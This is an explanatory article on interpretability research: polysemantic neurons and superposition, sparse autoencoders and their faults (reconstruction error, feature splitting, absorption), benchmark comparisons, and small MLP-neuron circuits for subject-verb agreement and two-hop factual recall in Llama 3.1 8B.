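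Probes found many MLP neurons that seemed to detect a single compound almost perfectly. For example, a neuron would be active for "prime factors" but not for "prime" or "factors" next to another word. On a much wider range of text, however, these neurons also responded to a great many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and a phrase beginning "International Coven". Looking at the examples that activated it most strongly would not have revealed either meaning, because 16 of the top 20 in 10 billion tokens of text were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

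Several such neurons can together identify a phrase that none of them identifies alone. Three neurons in one layer all responded to "social security", and each also responded to other text, sometimes more strongly. But the other text differed from neuron to neuron, so the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other combinations of tokens. For example, if each neuron has an activation of 2 for "social security" and up to 3 for text that doesn't activate the other two, the sum is 6 for the phrase and at most 3 for anything else.

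Phrases suit this scheme because the current token can complete only one two-token phrase. Only one of these features is therefore active at a time, which is the easy case for the network. In theory, neurons that take part in this kind of superposition should have large input weights and large negative constants, which filter out weak matches. The researchers found this pattern in the models, mostly in the first quarter of the layers.

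Some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to one kind of text. One was active for French, another for US patent documents, and a third for the word "return" only in programs written in the language Go. Setting such a neuron to zero made the model's predictions worse on that kind of text and hardly affected them elsewhere. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, removing the French neuron raised the loss (a measure of prediction error) on French text by 8%. In the largest, which has about 524,000, removing one neuron raised it by only 0.2%.

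The researchers say these neurons seem monosemantic, but that this is extremely hard to prove. The French neuron also responds to French names in other text, and ruling out a rare second meaning would require searching billions of tokens. Another neuron seemed to detect titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings.

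A probe can need several neurons to detect a property that isn't in superposition. For example, a probe for the names of athletes might need several because the model has a separate neuron for each sport.

### Sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic even when only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time.

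They explain this result with a model that has one on-off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is active only in the first context, the model predicts perfectly there and guesses among three tokens elsewhere, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is active in two of the contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two meanings, even though superposition is impossible here.

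They turned instead to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which look for the directions after the model has been trained. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, proposed the same remedy. An SAE takes the activations *x* of a layer and rewrites them as a sum of features:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

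Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature *i*, and $d_i$ is its direction, a list of numbers with one entry per neuron. The matrix $W_e$ and the two *b* terms are learned. The dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has neurons. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The second penalises activity, so only a few features are active at a time.

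The triangle shows how this penalty can lead to the right directions. When only B is active, *h* is (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains B's direction can reconstruct *h* with one feature at an activation of 1, so the penalty is 1 (leaving out λ). A dictionary whose features point along the axes needs two features, at 0.5 and 0.87, so the penalty is 1.37. If A, B and C are rarely active together, the dictionary of three features with the lowest penalty consists of their three directions.

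### Comparing features with neurons

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using activations from 8 billion tokens. The SAEs had from 512 to 131,072 features. The researchers mostly analyzed one with 4,096 features, leaving out 460 that were almost never active.

One of the researchers rated features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. To avoid the problem with top examples, the ratings covered weak and moderate activations as well as strong ones. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and any score above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

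In a larger test, the language model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron, then used the explanation to predict which tokens that feature or neuron would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which its activation was above 5. No neuron responded similarly. The neuron most correlated with the feature responded to a mixture of languages, and the feature's direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, so the model used it.

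The features were also more consistent than the neurons across two training runs with different seeds. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a new dictionary, they could make little sense of its features, except those for single tokens. So the interpretable features do not come from patterns in the text alone.

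This is good evidence that features were more interpretable than neurons in this model, but the comparison favours features in two ways. There were eight times as many features as neurons, so each feature could be more specific. A network with only 512 neurons may also have to use each one for more purposes than a large network would. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* later found a much smaller difference. But features had worked far better than neurons when Marks and colleagues removed gender from a profession classifier, though most of their neurons were not MLP neurons.

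### Reconstruction error, splitting and absorption

An SAE only approximates the activations it reconstructs. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides, or 94.5% with the largest dictionary. They expect each further gain to require more features than the last.

Researchers who use SAEs to trace a model's computation often add back the part that the SAEs miss as an error term. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, holds this error fixed, so that the model gives the same outputs with the SAEs inserted as without them. Some of the model's behaviour may then depend on the error term, which no feature describes.

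Features also change with the size of the dictionary. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer files as letters and digits. With 4,096, they found three. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third, which puzzled them at first, responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384, they found many more. This is called feature splitting, and it can reveal distinctions that nobody had thought to look for. But it also means that no dictionary size is obviously the one that captures the model's own concepts.

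Absorption is a more troublesome fault. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake". Both should be active on "snake". If their directions are perpendicular and each needs an activation of 1, the penalty is 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them could produce the same output with an activation of 1.41. Training may therefore build the first letter into the "snake" feature and leave the S feature inactive on "snake". A researcher who reads the S feature's examples will see only words that begin with S, and won't notice that "snake" is missing.

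*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured both problems in a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, using features for the first letters of words. A probe for words starting with L improved sharply when it could use two features instead of one, a sign that the L feature had split, while a probe for N hardly changed. Absorption was more common in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer features active at a time. Both choices are meant to make features more specific, but they also leave more gaps in the general ones.

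### Tests against simpler methods

If features are the concepts a model uses, they should be useful for practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page. They trained some probes on SAE features from Gemma 2 9B and others directly on the model's hidden state.

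The researchers expected features to help most when the data were poor, so they also tested the probes with very few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test texts that differed from the training texts. The SAE probes did not improve results on average in any of these conditions. With ordinary data, they beat the best of the other methods on only 2.2% of the datasets.

One feature was described as responding to mentions of living rooms. It identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on French translations was only 0.64. It was not active on the French phrase at all, so it was closer to a detector of the English phrase than to a representation of the concept.

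Kantamneni and colleagues also found a feature that was active on ungrammatical sentences, and used it to discover that a well-known grammar dataset had many wrong labels. An ordinary probe found such errors too, but the feature classified the mislabelled sentences more accurately.

This is a demanding test for SAEs because a probe on the hidden state has all the information that goes into the SAE, including whatever the SAE loses. Features can therefore help only by making the right pattern easier to learn. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might give only a small advantage, and they don't regard their results as a wholesale critique of SAEs.

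SAEs also did poorly at steering. In *AxBench* (2025), which tests methods for making a model's replies reflect a chosen concept, simple baselines outperformed them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underrated SAEs. When they selected and labelled the features with a supervised method, SAEs performed almost as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes little compute and that the benchmark uses for comparison. SAEs therefore do contain features that steer well, and part of the earlier problem was finding them. But much of the appeal of SAEs was that they could find concepts without supervision.

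### A circuit of 200 MLP neurons

SAE features also became popular as the units of circuits, the small parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. Researchers generally believed that circuits made of neurons would be too large to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenged this belief with a test of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. (Arora and Wu had also worked on *AxBench*.)

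They took the test from Marks and colleagues, who had used it to study circuits of features. It has four sentence patterns, from "the parents" to "the athlete that the managers like". For each pattern, 300 pairs of singular and plural versions were used to find the circuit and 40 to evaluate it. The measure *m* is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

A circuit here is a set of neurons or features, each at a particular position in the sentence. To evaluate it, Arora and colleagues set everything outside the circuit to its average value and measured *m*. They then did the reverse, setting only the circuit to its average value:

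$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

*M* is the intact model, *C* is the model with only the circuit working, $\bar{C}$ is the model with everything but the circuit working, and ∅ is the model with nothing working. Each *m* is an average over the test sentences. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

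Suppose *m* is 4.2 in the intact model and 0.2 with all its components disabled. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.2)/(4.2 − 0.2), or 0.9. If the rest of the model alone gives 0.6, the completeness is (0.6 − 0.2)/(4.2 − 0.2), or 0.1.

The two measures detect different faults. If a model has two copies of a mechanism, a circuit containing only one copy can be perfectly faithful, but its completeness will be poor because the model still works when that circuit is removed. The sentiment neuron was incomplete in the same way as an input to a classifier, which still worked without it.

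Arora and colleagues found that circuits made from MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from MLP outputs, which earlier comparisons had treated as neurons. An MLP output is what the whole block adds to one coordinate of the hidden state. The hidden state has no privileged basis, and a single active MLP neuron can change thousands of its coordinates through the neuron's output weights. Counting outputs may therefore give thousands of units where one neuron was responsible.

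MLP neurons still came out somewhat behind SAE features, until Arora and colleagues also changed how they chose the units.

### A better way to choose the neurons

Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would take too long, so researchers estimate each neuron's importance from a slope, which is how much *m* changes for a small change in the neuron's activation. The common method of integrated gradients averages this slope over several steps between the neuron's activations in the two sentences. Liu and colleagues had used a similar method for gender bias. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, which is slow, and the estimates can be noisy in deep networks.

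Their alternative, called RelP, needs only one step:

$$\mathrm{RelP}_v = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m_{\text{replacement}}}{\partial v}$$

Here Δ*v* is the difference in neuron *v*'s activation between the two sentences. The slope comes from a replacement model, which gives the same output as the original but treats parts of each nonlinear step as constant. For example, Llama uses a nonlinearity called SiLU, which multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input. For an input of 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. RelP treats the 0.88 as a constant, so the slope is 0.88, and the input times the slope equals the output exactly. The true slope at 2 is 1.09, which would give 2.18 and overstate the input's contribution.

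RelP also treats attention patterns as constant. Where Llama multiplies two values that both depend on the input, RelP halves the gradient. Otherwise each value would get credit for the whole product, and the total would be twice what it should be.

With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and they matched SAE circuits of similar size. Arora and colleagues ran these final tests on the original model, so the result doesn't depend on the replacement model being accurate. MLP neurons also did well when the researchers used single sentences instead of pairs to find circuits. Results from two Gemma 2 models support the main finding. On a separate benchmark with larger components, RelP only tied for the best average score, so its advantage may be specific to small units such as neurons.

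Two hundred neurons is a tiny share of the model's 458,752. It is far more than the LSTM's two cells for long-distance agreement, but far fewer than the about 4,500 hidden dimensions that Mueller and colleagues had to change in GPT-2 Medium. The models and tests differ, but the gap between MLP neurons and MLP outputs suggests that agreement looked so widely spread in transformers partly because researchers were counting hidden dimensions.

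The connections between the neurons were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

To answer the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced these steps using learned features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of SAEs. Arora and colleagues then looked for the same steps among the MLP neurons of a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

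RelP selected 257 neurons for this question. The researchers used Choi and colleagues' published automatic descriptions to pick out 23 whose labels seemed especially meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which matched the categories Lindsey and colleagues had found.

They then multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a constant. This changed the model's most likely answer for every group except "state". For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state.

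The most important neuron in the "say a capital" group, in layer 23, had a strong effect by itself. Arora and colleagues scaled its activation to between 0 and 2 times the normal level on 50 questions of this kind. In most cases, this could change the most likely answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The model then stopped at the result of the first step. Huang and colleagues had found no such neuron in their tests of GPT-2 XL.

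The neuron's effect across many questions is stronger evidence than the six groups. The researchers chose the groups by reading the labels, which can be unreliable, and left out more than 200 of the selected neurons. They also chose the steering strength for each group separately.

### What a small circuit leaves open

A small circuit is compatible with superposition. In a toy network with two sets of features, Elhage and colleagues found that features that occurred together had nearly perpendicular directions, even though the network stored more features than it had dimensions. Within a narrow range of inputs, the features hardly interfered with one another. The agreement test has only four sentence patterns, so a neuron could have one clear role in all of them and still respond to something unrelated in other text, such as a recipe. The circuit's small size shows that this task depends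 on few neurons, but it doesn't establish how many meanings each neuron has.

It also doesn't show that the neurons are as easy to interpret as the features, because the main comparison only counted units. Arora and colleagues say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better ways to group and describe neurons, and have since built a system called ADAG that automates much of this work. They also recommend that researchers compare any new kind of learned feature with MLP neurons.

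They suggest that newer architectures may have made neurons more useful as units of analysis. Llama's MLPs multiply two values together, which may let them represent more features without activating more neurons. Mixture-of-experts models go further by sending each token through only some of their MLPs. If this is right, the 512-neuron model that Bricken and colleagues studied may have been unusually hard to understand through its neurons.

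Other researchers have trained models to have small circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that forcing more weights to be zero makes the circuits easier to understand but the model less capable. A LessWrong forum post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicates the main results but presents evidence that the method for extracting these circuits can misrepresent how the model works. It warns against searching only for the smallest circuit that performs a task well, since the model may perform the task in another way. The completeness test partly guards against this problem for the Llama circuits, because removing a circuit that the model didn't rely on would have left its agreement intact.
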